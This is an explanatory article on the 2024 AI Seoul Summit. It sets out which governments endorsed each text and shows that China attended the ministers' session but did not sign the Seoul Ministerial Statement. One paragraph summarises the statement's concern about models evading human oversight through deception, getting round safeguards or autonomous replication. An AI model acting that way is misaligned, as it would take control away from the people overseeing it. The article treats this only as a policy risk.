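# The claim that China endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit

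## The AI Seoul Summit and what its ministers agreed

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence, on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the second day, ministers adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement. China did not endorse it, although some accounts say it did. Chinese officials attended that day and joined the discussion, but the parties to the statement are 27 other countries and the European Union. The trade news service MLex reported the same day that China was present at the ministerial meetings but was not part of the agreements.

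Being invited to a summit, sending a representative and endorsing the resulting statement are separate things, and one does not establish the others. At Seoul, the three did not always match. They differed in several ways, and China's is the best-known case.

### The summit and its two sessions

The series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, when the British government brought together officials, company executives and researchers to discuss "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration there, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety Summit 2024*. The participants also decided to meet again roughly every six months, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. Seoul hosted the second summit, which its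 organisers billed as a "mini summit", and they widened the agenda from safety to innovation and inclusivity. Paris followed in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026.

Heads of government met online on the first day of the summit, in a session co-chaired by President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The official programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), set aside time for a limited number of participants to report on how they were keeping the promises they had made at Bletchley. The session lasted an hour and 42 minutes, according to the timings in *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and Kishida took part by video message.

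The guest list for the leaders' online session was small. *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (Nam, 2024) reported on the eve of the summit that the hosts had invited the leaders of the Group of Seven, Singapore and Australia, along with the heads of bodies such as the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. They had not invited China, though Beijing had confirmed that a ranking official would attend the ministers' session the next day. The hosts' own account rules out a refusal by China, which a reader could easily infer from the Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public, *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit* (2024), which said China "doesn't plan to participate" in the online session. When reporters asked the South Korean presidential office why it had not invited China, an official answered that the invitations had been discussed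 mainly among those who attended the Bletchley summit, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. China had attended Bletchley, so this answer explains nothing unless the official meant the leaders' part of that meeting. CSIS supports that reading, reporting that the Seoul hosts reused the Bletchley invitation list, which included China only for the ministerial meeting.

Ministers met in person on the second day at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, hosted by Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's science minister, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. It was a wider gathering, with about 30 countries invited by the Japanese foreign ministry's count. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes two working sessions,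 one on strengthening AI safety and one on "sustainability and resilience", which covered energy, jobs and disinformation. In its closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), the British government wrote that China had engaged in that day's discussions on AI safety.

Governments left Seoul with three texts, all of which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints in full:

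- The **Seoul Declaration**, from the leaders' session on 21 May, is a page or so of general principles. Ten countries and the European Union call in it for AI governance rules that work across borders, and for cooperation on safety research. President Yoon valued it, The Asia Business Daily reported, as an agreement among heads of government, one level above the ministerial agreement at Bletchley.
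- The **Seoul Statement of Intent** is the annex to that declaration, from the same eleven parties. It concerns the science of AI safety, and its practical aim is an international network through which public research bodies can share test methods and information about models.
- The **Seoul Ministerial Statement**, from the ministers' session on 22 May, is the longest of the three and has the most parties.

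The summit also produced a fourth document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but companies, not governments, made those commitments. One of the first 16 companies to make them, Zhipu AI, is Chinese, but its commitments applied only to the company.

### The text of the Seoul Ministerial Statement

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) has 19 numbered paragraphs. The first begins "We, the Ministers of", then names the 27 countries and "the representative of the European Union". The rest is written in the first person plural, so phrases such as "we recognize" and "we plan" apply only to those listed. In the second paragraph, they link the statement to Bletchley and promise "actionable items" in place of general aims.

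The statement's six paragraphs on safety contain most of what was new in May 2024. The ministers start with the need to guard against AI risks of every kind, present and future, and with familiar principles such as transparency, accountability and human oversight. They then accept that their governments should set up frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models that are on the market or open to the public in their jurisdictions, promote credible outside evaluations of models developed there that could pose severe risks, and help identify *thresholds*.

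A threshold here is the point at which the risk from a model would be severe if nobody took measures to reduce it. The aim is to set thresholds in advance, so that governments and developers do not have to argue about what counts as dangerous after a model with the relevant ability exists. The ministers list factors that might inform this judgement: what a model can do and tends to do, how well its safeguards withstand deliberate attack, its foreseeable uses and misuses, the larger system around it, and how many people it reaches.

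The Seoul Ministerial Statement gives two examples of "severe" risks. The first is a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The ministers connect this risk to existing law, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. The second is a model with the ability or tendency to evade human oversight. It might do so by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by "autonomous replication and adaptation", which means copying or altering itself without a person's explicit approval. The ministers are more tentative about this second risk. They note that better empirical data is needed on highly agentic models, which can carry out long tasks by themselves, but accept that governments and developers must prevent both misuse and misalignment, in which a system pursues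 aims its makers did not intend.

Near the end of the statement, the ministers set out their plan for thresholds. They would work with companies, civil society and academics to identify them, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. The British press release describes the plan more strongly, as countries agreeing for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". "Shared" is a fair reading of the plan, but the statement never applies the word to thresholds. It also sets no threshold and no deadline for setting one.

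The Frontier AI Safety Commitments gave companies a parallel task. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) explains that each firm was to publish the thresholds at which it would deem a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Donelan similarly said that companies would settle the point past which they would not release a model, while countries would work out together where risks become severe. The ministers' statement leaves the particular responsibility for a system's safety with its developer.

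The ministers also planned to share good practice and evaluation datasets "as appropriate", and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. They would do this through AI safety institutes, the government bodies that a few countries had begun to set up to test advanced models, or through similar bodies. They also looked forward to the final version of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review of the evidence whose interim edition had come out just before the summit.

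On innovation, the ministers say governments should fund research, train workers, and provide a legal framework that covers personal data and intellectual property. They see benefits from AI in public administration, welfare, education and health care, and they want to make it easier for small firms, start-ups and universities to get computing and other AI resources.

Under the same heading, the ministers encourage developers and users of AI to consider how much energy and other resources their systems consume. They also encourage companies to run environmentally friendly data centres and to adopt low-power AI chips, which the statement mentions in only one sentence. The chips were a South Korean interest, as the local coverage shows. The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors* (2024) put them in its headline, and Lee spoke afterwards of sharing successful cases of their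 use.

In the part on inclusivity, the ministers say that the benefits of AI should be shared equitably, including with vulnerable groups. They commit to promoting AI education and narrowing digital divides within and between countries, and they want developing countries to take part in joint research and discussions of governance. They refer to human rights both in this part and in the part on safety, where they affirm the importance of acting consistently with international human rights law.

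### How a government signs a text of this kind

The statement has no signature block, no clause on entry into force and no procedure for ratification. The hosts and the parties use different words for joining it. The British press release calls the 27 countries and the European Union "signatories". The British government's page for the text, *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (2024), says countries "agreed" it. Japan's communications ministry writes that they "adopted" it, and Australia's industry department that they "signed" it. All of these words, and "endorsed" too, refer to a government's consent to be named as a party to the text. The preamble and the host's list of signatories therefore show which parties endorsed the statement, and both contain the same 28 names.

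The Seoul Ministerial Statement has no sentence that settles whether it is legally binding, so readers have to infer the answer. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, has been drafting conclusions on this kind of document. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the first five on behalf of the drafting committee. Under the committee's approach, the answer depends on the common intention of the participants. If the text says it is not legally binding, that is normally sufficient. If it doesn't, one considers the other indications as a whole, case by case, and a label such as "memorandum" or "statement" is not conclusive. These conclusions are drafts, and the Commission has yet to work out its list of indications.

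The Seoul Ministerial Statement is a political commitment without legal force. National guidance on drafting non-binding texts is fairly good evidence of this, especially when it comes from governments that joined the statement. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* recommends avoiding "shall", "agree" and "undertake" in such texts and using phrases like "intend to" instead. *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, from the country's foreign ministry, DFAT, gives similar advice and lists joint statements as a non-binding form. The Seoul ministers never use "shall" or "agree". They affirm, recognize, encourage, plan, intend and aim. Their firmest wording is about the level of "We are committed to", usually followed by a verb like "promoting" or "supporting". The Australian guidance also recommends against formal preambles, and the statement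 has a section headed "Preamble", but this counts for little against the rest of the wording.

Attending the Seoul summit did not amount to endorsing its texts. China had a delegation at the ministers' session but did not join the ministerial statement. The Asia Business Daily counted 28 parties to the statement and 21 delegations at the session, including the United Nations, so some governments joined the statement without sending a delegation. Australia is likewise a party to the Seoul Declaration, but the Japanese foreign ministry did not list it among those at the leaders' session and noted that it took part "only in the outcome document".

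The statement is not binding, so its force depends largely on which governments endorsed it. According to State Department guidance, a non-binding instrument may carry "significant moral or political weight", but only the governments that accepted it are subject to that weight. Those governments acknowledged a role in identifying thresholds for severe risk and in managing the risks of frontier models within their own jurisdictions, and others can remind them of this at the next summit. China made no such acknowledgement in the Seoul text, although it had discussed the same subjects on the same day and companies in its jurisdiction were building models of the kind the ministers had in mind.

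## Who attended and who signed each document

China's government signed the Bletchley Declaration but none of the texts that governments agreed in Seoul. Three Chinese companies have joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, one at the summit and two in February 2025.

| Document | Date | Kind of party | Number | China or a Chinese company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Governments and the EU | 28 countries and the EU (29 countries since October 2024) | China |
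| Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | Governments, through their leaders, and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | Neither |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Governments, through their ministers, and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | Neither |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | Companies | 16 (20 since February 2025) | Zhipu AI; since February 2025 also MiniMax and 01.AI |

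### The 27 countries and the European Union

The British government, as co-host, published the list of signatories on the day the ministers met, in the notes to its closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. Lee Jong-ho, the South Korean minister, gave the same total in that release, "27 nations and the EU". Two days later, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources each published the same list.

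The Japanese release is the most useful of these records because it contains separate lists of the "main participants" in the ministers' session and the parties that adopted the statement. Comparing the two lists gives the following groups of governments.

- Eighteen countries attended and endorsed the statement: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union did too, with the European Commission at the session.
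- Nine countries endorsed the statement but are not on the attendance list: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria.
- One country, China, attended and did not endorse the statement.

The ministry's attendance list has 19 governments. All of them except China signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, as did nine governments not on the list, for a total of 27. The United Nations, which is not a government, also attended the session and is not a party to the statement.

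"Main participants" may not mean all participants, so the figure of nine is less certain than the figure of 27. There is some reason to think the list of governments is complete, because the ministry ended its list of companies with "etc." but not its list of governments. South Korean figures also match the list. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024), a dispatch from the Korean agency Yonhap, puts attendance at 19 countries plus the United Nations and the European Commission, which matches The Asia Business Daily's count of 21 delegations. If Kenya, for example, attended but the Japanese officials left it out, it would belong with the 18, but this would not change how China is classified.

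Yonhap's report also gives the South Korean science ministry's count of the parties, "28 countries and international organizations", which The Asia Business Daily shortened to "28 countries". The parties were 27 countries and the European Union. Neither report lists them, but the British, Japanese and Australian records do, as does the statement itself. The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*, a report on Lee's welcoming remarks, gives the attendance as 19 countries and lists China fourth among those it names.

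### What the British hosts recorded about China

British officials mentioned China separately, a few paragraphs below the list of signatories in the same press release. They wrote that China "participated in-person", with people from government, civil society, academia and leading companies, and "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety", which covered areas of collaboration before the next summit, in France. The British government looked forward to "continued engagement with China on this work".

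This note, from the government that co-chaired the session, confirms that China attended. It also makes an accidental omission from the list very unlikely. The government had China in mind when it wrote the release and wanted to present China's involvement in a good light. A Chinese signature would have been much better news than attendance, but the government reported only attendance.

The British government's participants list, part of the *AI Seoul Summit* guidance, includes the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Science, the technology company Tencent and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. It has 20 governments, while the Japanese list has 19. The extra one is Italy, probably because the British list covers both days of the summit. Daum's *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024), a Korea Herald story, reports that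 Italy's leader and an OECD representative joined the online session on 21 May. Like Italy, the OECD is on the British list but not the Japanese one.

The British list has 19 governments besides China, and all 19 signed the ministerial statement. Eight more countries signed without appearing on the list. China is the only government on either list of attendees that is not a party to the statement.

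The official *AI Seoul Summit* programme gives a higher figure, stating that the ministers' session would include representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN "who are participating in the International AI Safety Report", the scientific review that the ministers discussed that day. Thirty is not the number of governments on the attendance lists or the number that signed.

New Zealand is one of the countries missing from both attendance lists, but its science and technology minister, Judith Collins, later said "In May we signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement", in an announcement reproduced in Scoop's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*. The British government last updated its participants list on 13 June 2024, three weeks after the summit, and New Zealand is still not on it.

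### The change from Bletchley

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's official text from the first summit, ends with a single list of names under the words "The countries represented were". That list served for both attendance and agreement, whereas the UK government published separate lists for the two at the Seoul summit.

Of the 28 countries on the Bletchley list, all but Brazil, China and Ireland also endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Mexico and New Zealand, which were not on the Bletchley list, joined these 25 at Seoul, for a total of 27. The two lists therefore look nearly the same at a glance.

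Brazil and Ireland are on neither of the Seoul attendance lists. Of the countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, only China is recorded as attending the Seoul summit but not signing the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

Ireland belongs to the European Union, whose representative endorsed the statement, but that does not make Ireland a signatory. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain are also members, and each endorsed the statement in its own name, which suggests that nobody treated the EU's endorsement as a substitute for a member state's. Brazil and China have no such indirect connection to the statement.

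### Whether anyone joined later

Governments can join a text of this kind after the summit, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024. The British government recorded the date in a line beneath the original list. The current Bletchley page therefore shows 29 countries. Subtracting Brazil, China and Ireland and adding Mexico again gives 27.

The British government also recorded the companies that joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments late. The update history of its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added organisations to the list on 7 February 2025.

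The governments' texts from Seoul have no such entry. The AI Seoul Summit page for the ministerial statement doesn't mention a new party, and the page for the leaders' texts, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), shows only its original publication date, 21 May 2024. The Australian government's page still listed the same 27 countries and the EU in July 2026. A government could declare its support without the UK or Australia updating a web page, but the British practice with New Zealand makes it likely that a late signature would have been recorded, and China's would have made news.

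### The leaders' declaration and its annex

The parties to the Seoul Declaration are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The official text, published by the UK government as *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), lists them in its opening sentence. The UK government's press release of the same day, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, lists the same eleven as signatories of both the declaration and its annex.

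South Korea's record of the annex, the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), lists the same eleven parties in its first paragraph. Yang (2024), reporting from Hong Kong for the Chinese newspaper China Daily on 22 May, also listed the declaration's backers correctly, without China, in *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration*.

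All ten of these countries and the EU endorsed the ministerial statement the following day, along with 17 other countries. China endorsed neither document. The hosts had not invited it to the leaders' session, which explains its absence from the leaders' declaration. Its absence from the ministerial statement needs a different explanation, because Chinese officials attended the meeting where the other governments adopted it.

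The Korea Herald included Australia's leader among those who joined the online session, which conflicts with the Japanese foreign ministry's record.

### The companies

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere of Canada; Mistral AI of France; Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu AI of China.

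The British government called the agreement a world first, partly because companies from both the United States and China had joined. Its press release includes supportive statements from Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, and from three other people at Chinese institutions: Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Center for Long-term AI and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. The release does not identify any of the four as speaking for the Chinese government.

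Under the commitments, companies take advice on their risk thresholds from trusted bodies, including "home governments as appropriate". Zhipu's home government is the Chinese government, which could have some influence on how Zhipu carries out its promises.

The companies that attended also differed from those that signed. Tencent, a Chinese company, is on both the British and the Japanese lists of participants but was not among the 16 companies that signed. Zhipu, the Chinese company that did sign, is not on the British list, and neither is Inflection AI, another signatory.

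Fourteen companies also announced a Seoul AI Business Pledge on 22 May at the AI Global Forum, a side event of the summit. Yonhap named eight of the companies, all South Korean or American. The pledge is separate from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and governments were not parties to it.

Four more companies joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025) identified them as the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. MiniMax, backed by Alibaba and Tencent, makes character-based chatbots and models that handle several kinds of media. 01.AI, founded by Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open-source language models. Zhipu had been the only Chinese company until then, so three of the 20 signatories were now Chinese.

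The companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit. None of the three Chinese companies has done so, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, who note that the failure is not unique to China, since eight of the 20 signatories have not kept the promise. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also shows no published framework for Inflection AI, Mistral AI or the Technology Innovation Institute. The Chinese record is still weaker than that of the other 17 signatories, of which five have not published a framework.

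## How the mistaken claim arises

The clearest published instance of the claim is in *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, a brief from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada by Tae Yeon Eom, a research scholar there. Eom correctly says that no Chinese official attended the leaders' session or signed the Seoul Declaration. But the same sentence also says that Chinese representatives and China-based AI companies were invited to the ministers' session and the AI Global Forum, the side event of 22 May, where "they signed ministerial and business statements".

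The part about ministers is wrong even if "representatives" means Chinese academics or executives, because only governments and the European Union are parties to the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

The part about business is doubtful. The forum's business text was the Seoul AI Business Pledge. The Yonhap dispatch carried by the Philippine News Agency names eight companies, and The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024) adds SK Telecom. None of the nine is Chinese. Eom may have been thinking of Zhipu AI, but the promise Zhipu is known to have made was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which came a day earlier.

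One brief is poor evidence of a widespread error. Most writing on the summit either describes China's position correctly or is vague about it, though the vague accounts could easily mislead a reader. Eom's sentence conflates attendance with agreement, and Chinese companies with the Chinese state. Three other possible causes are the number 28, the similar titles of the Seoul texts, and the belief that the Bletchley group returned unchanged. All three appear in print, but it is only an inference that they have led anyone to say China signed.

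### What South Korea's presidential office said

Eom's next sentence cites the South Korean president's office, so the mistake could have started there, but the office's known remarks do not suggest that it did. At the briefing on 20 May, its officials mentioned China's attendance but not a signature. According to The Asia Business Daily, the office's science adviser, Park Sang-wook, said that participating countries were still consulting on the wording of the summit declaration.

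Eom's brief is the only source for the office's view after the summit. According to the brief, the office thought continued engagement could lead to Chinese leaders taking part in future AI summits, which is again about attendance. Eom gives no date or direct quotation, and does not attribute the claim about signing to the office.

### Presence read as consent

Eom's sentence goes directly from an invitation to a signature. A hurried reader of the official records could do the same. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications put China third in its alphabetical list of governments at the ministers' session. The list of parties to the statement, which omits China, comes much further down the page, in brackets, and a reader who stops at the first list will see no hint of the omission.

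Inconsistent wording adds to the confusion. The Seoul Declaration, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses "the participants to this Declaration" to mean its parties. The British government's *AI Seoul Summit* guidance uses "participants" to mean those who took part in the meeting, including China. The Bletchley Declaration's title includes the phrase "by Countries Attending", which was accurate for that summit. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reused the phrase for its page of Seoul texts, although China attended the Seoul summit and agreed to none of them.

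Some press and academic writing leaves the same gap. The Washington Times (2024) wrote that the summit's agreements were not binding and, in the next sentence, that "China joined the summit" while Russia did not. The story names the right parties to the Seoul Declaration but never mentions the ministerial statement, so readers cannot learn from it that China was present for that statement but did not endorse it.

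*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on institutions for governing advanced AI, praises China's "high-level and productive participation" in the summits. It later quotes the ministers' plan for risk thresholds and describes it as something "states agreed". Both statements are true, but China was not one of those states, and the paper does not say so.

### A company's promise read as China's

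The UK government announced on 21 May that AI companies from around the world "including the US, China, Middle East and Europe" had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This is accurate, but leaving out the word "companies" turns it into a statement about countries.

British officials used nearly the same phrase the next day in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the release announcing the ministerial statement. The phrase appears two paragraphs after the announcement, so a reader skimming for China first sees it mentioned as the home of a company that signed something. The release mentions the Chinese government's participation in discussions only near the end, in the notes.

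The Washington Times listed China first among the companies' home countries and left out Canada and France. Under a heading dated May 2024, Zhang and colleagues describe 20 companies as signing, including MiniMax and 01.AI, which signed later. This makes the Chinese share of the Seoul commitments look larger than it was at the time.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) distinguishes between the Chinese government and the Chinese company Zhipu. It treats China's absence from the ministerial statement as a sign that the consensus reached at Bletchley had limits, and Zhipu's commitment as a sign that Chinese industry was still engaged.

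### The number 28

Twenty-eight countries, including China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. The Seoul Ministerial Statement also has 28 parties, but that count includes the European Union and not China.

*One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*, an article in the Korean newspaper The Asia Business Daily, described Bletchley as a meeting of 28 countries "including Korea, the United States, and China". Two days later, the newspaper reported in a headline that ministers had adopted the Seoul statement with the participation of "28 Countries". Someone who read both could reasonably have concluded that these were the same 28 countries.

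Academic papers have also misstated the Bletchley figure by counting the European Union among the 28 countries. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) refers to "28 participants", including China and the EU, and *Solutions for frontier AI safety* to "28 countries including the US, China and the EU". This makes the Bletchley total appear to have the same make-up as the Seoul total of 27 countries and the EU.

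Even governments that signed the statement have been imprecise about the count. The Japanese communications ministry wrote that "27 countries and region" adopted it, then listed 28 names. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) wrote that Australia took part in the summit "with 27 other countries and the European Union", which makes 28 countries, one more than signed. The department may have miscounted, or it may have included China, which attended the ministers' session but did not sign.

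The figure can thus refer to at least four groups:

| What someone may be counting | What makes up the 28 | Is China included? |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 | 28 countries, with the EU extra | Yes |
| Guests of the British government at Bletchley | 27 countries and the EU | Yes |
| Parties to the Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | No |
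| Countries that signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement or attended the ministers' session | 28 countries, with the EU extra | Yes |

Eom's brief gives the figure "28 countries" for both summits. It says officials from 28 countries held discussions in Seoul, although only 19 countries attended by the South Korean count. The figure may have helped to produce the mistake, but the brief doesn't prove this because it doesn't name the 28 countries.

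### Similar titles

The leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration "for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI". A day later, the ministers agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement "for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity". The Japanese communications ministry blended the two titles in its release. The body calls the ministers' text a statement "for the Development of Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI", which is nearly the leaders' title, while the attachment at the foot of the section has the correct title.

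The Australian department put all three governmental texts on a page called "The Seoul Declaration". The page's introduction gives the right number of parties for each text, but the name can now refer to either one text or the whole set. A reader can then take a statement about China that is accurate for one text and apply it to another.

Something like this may have happened in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, which says China "refrained from signing" the Seoul Declaration. China did not sign it, so the paper does not repeat the mistaken claim. But "refrained" suggests that China could have signed and chose not to, when it was not invited to the leaders' session. The word would suit the ministerial statement better. Still, the wording is partly defensible, because a country that did not attend a meeting can sometimes join its declaration later, as New Zealand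 did with the Bletchley Declaration.

Seoul also hosted a summit on military AI in September 2024, which could cause another mix-up of names. China did not endorse that summit's document either, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024).

### The belief that the Bletchley group came back whole

A reader could mistakenly infer from *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a memo from the Oxford Martin School at the University of Oxford, that China also signed in Seoul. The memo lists the 28 participants at Bletchley, including China, and explains that all of them attended, joined the discussions and signed the Bletchley Declaration. Shortly afterwards, it describes Seoul as bringing together "the same 28 participants in total" in the same format. It does not say that they all signed again in Seoul, and the main outcome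 it reports from that summit is the companies' commitments.

The memo lists the 28 guests the British government invited, which were 27 countries and the European Union, so the United Kingdom is not on the list. The Seoul signatories were also 27 countries and the European Union, but Brazil, China and Ireland were not among them.

Judging by the attendance lists, which lack Brazil and Ireland, the same group did not attend either. CSIS made a narrower claim about the *invitation* list and noted that attendance was down, but it also described the leaders' session as convening "the same governments" as the first summit. The memo's sentence may be roughly right if it is about invitations, but it is wrong if it describes who came.

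### Reports that had it right

Correct reports were available within hours. *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (Landi, 2024), a story in the British newspaper The Independent, reported that China had been involved in the talks but "did not sign the statement". The story is timestamped 12:33 London time on 22 May. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) followed about two hours later and included the words "but not including China" in its opening sentence.

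*AI Seoul Summit*, a report in the trade publication Computer Weekly, gives the right total for each summit and prints every name on the Seoul list. The Korea Economic Institute of America's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* also gives the right total for Seoul. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, an item in the AI newsletter The Batch, names the wrong Korean institute as the venue but correctly reports that China's representatives "didn't join this agreement".

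China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, had every reason to report a Chinese signature. Its article from the day after the ministers met, *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (Yang, 2024), lists the parties to the Seoul Declaration and mentions Zhipu's commitment, but does not say that the Chinese government signed anything.

### How to check a claim about a summit

Three questions are enough to test a claim that a country signed something at a summit.

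1. Which text? "The Seoul agreement" could be any of five documents: the Seoul Declaration, its annex, the ministerial statement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments or the Seoul AI Business Pledge. Governments are parties only to the first three. If a report doesn't give a title, the subject helps: a plan for governments to work on risk thresholds comes from the ministerial statement.
2. Which day? The leaders and the 16 companies made their promises on 21 May, and the ministers and the business forum followed on 22 May. The Washington Times had world leaders agreeing on the Wednesday, when their session had been on the Tuesday. The date matters because the Chinese government took part only on the second day.
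3. Whose list? A list of participants is evidence of attendance. For consent, one needs the names in the text itself, which the AI Seoul Summit ministerial statement has in its first paragraph, or a list that the host describes as signatories. One has to read the names, because a matching total proves little.

Eom's claim passes the first two questions, because it concerns the ministerial statement and Chinese officials attended the session on 22 May, but it fails the third.

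## Why China may have stayed out, and what it signed before and after

China's government does not appear to have publicly explained why it stayed out of the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Foreign ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin gave four daily briefings between 21 and 24 May 2024, and in the transcripts neither he nor the reporters mention the summit. The closest exchange is in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on May 21, 2024*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Bloomberg asked about the AI talks that China and the United States had held in Geneva the week before, and Wang answered that China was ready to work with the United States on AI, including on reducing its risks.

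Yang's article in China Daily didn't explain the absence either. Another body, such as the science ministry, may have commented in Chinese. Trivium China noted the absence within two days in *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024). Without an official account, every explanation is an inference, and analysts first offered several of these explanations for a different summit.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

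China's decision in Seoul is easier to judge alongside its decisions on similar texts. The table includes the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a separate series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. All seven texts are non-binding.

| Date | Meeting | Did China endorse the text? | Did the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM, The Hague | Yes | Yes |
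| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Yes | Yes |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, ministers' session | No | Yes |
| September 2024 | REAIM, Seoul | No | Yes |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Yes | No |
| Early February 2026 | REAIM, A Coruña | No | No |
| Late February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Yes | Yes |

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, reports how many countries endorsed each of the military texts. More than 50 endorsed the 2023 "Call to Action", and more than 60 endorsed the 2024 "Blueprint for Action". Only 40 of the 85 states present endorsed the 2026 text.

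China sent a delegation led by a deputy director general from the foreign ministry's arms control department to the September 2024 meeting in Seoul, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. When reporters asked about the blueprint afterwards, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning said the delegation had "elaborated on China's principles of AI governance" and pointed to an initiative of China's own. Fox News reported the answer but called China's reasons unclear, which is fair because Mao did not say why the delegation withheld support.

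Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the Paris summit's statement, as did the European Union and the African Union, according to China Daily (2025). President Xi Jinping sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, as his special representative. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, unlike the Seoul statement, even though Chinese participation in the New Delhi summit was reportedly low. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, a newsletter item from DeepLearning.AI, quotes a participant who called it "almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year. China is number 15 on the alphabetical list of 90 countries and two international organisations published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). When the text came out, Fortune (2026) reported 88 endorsements, including China's.

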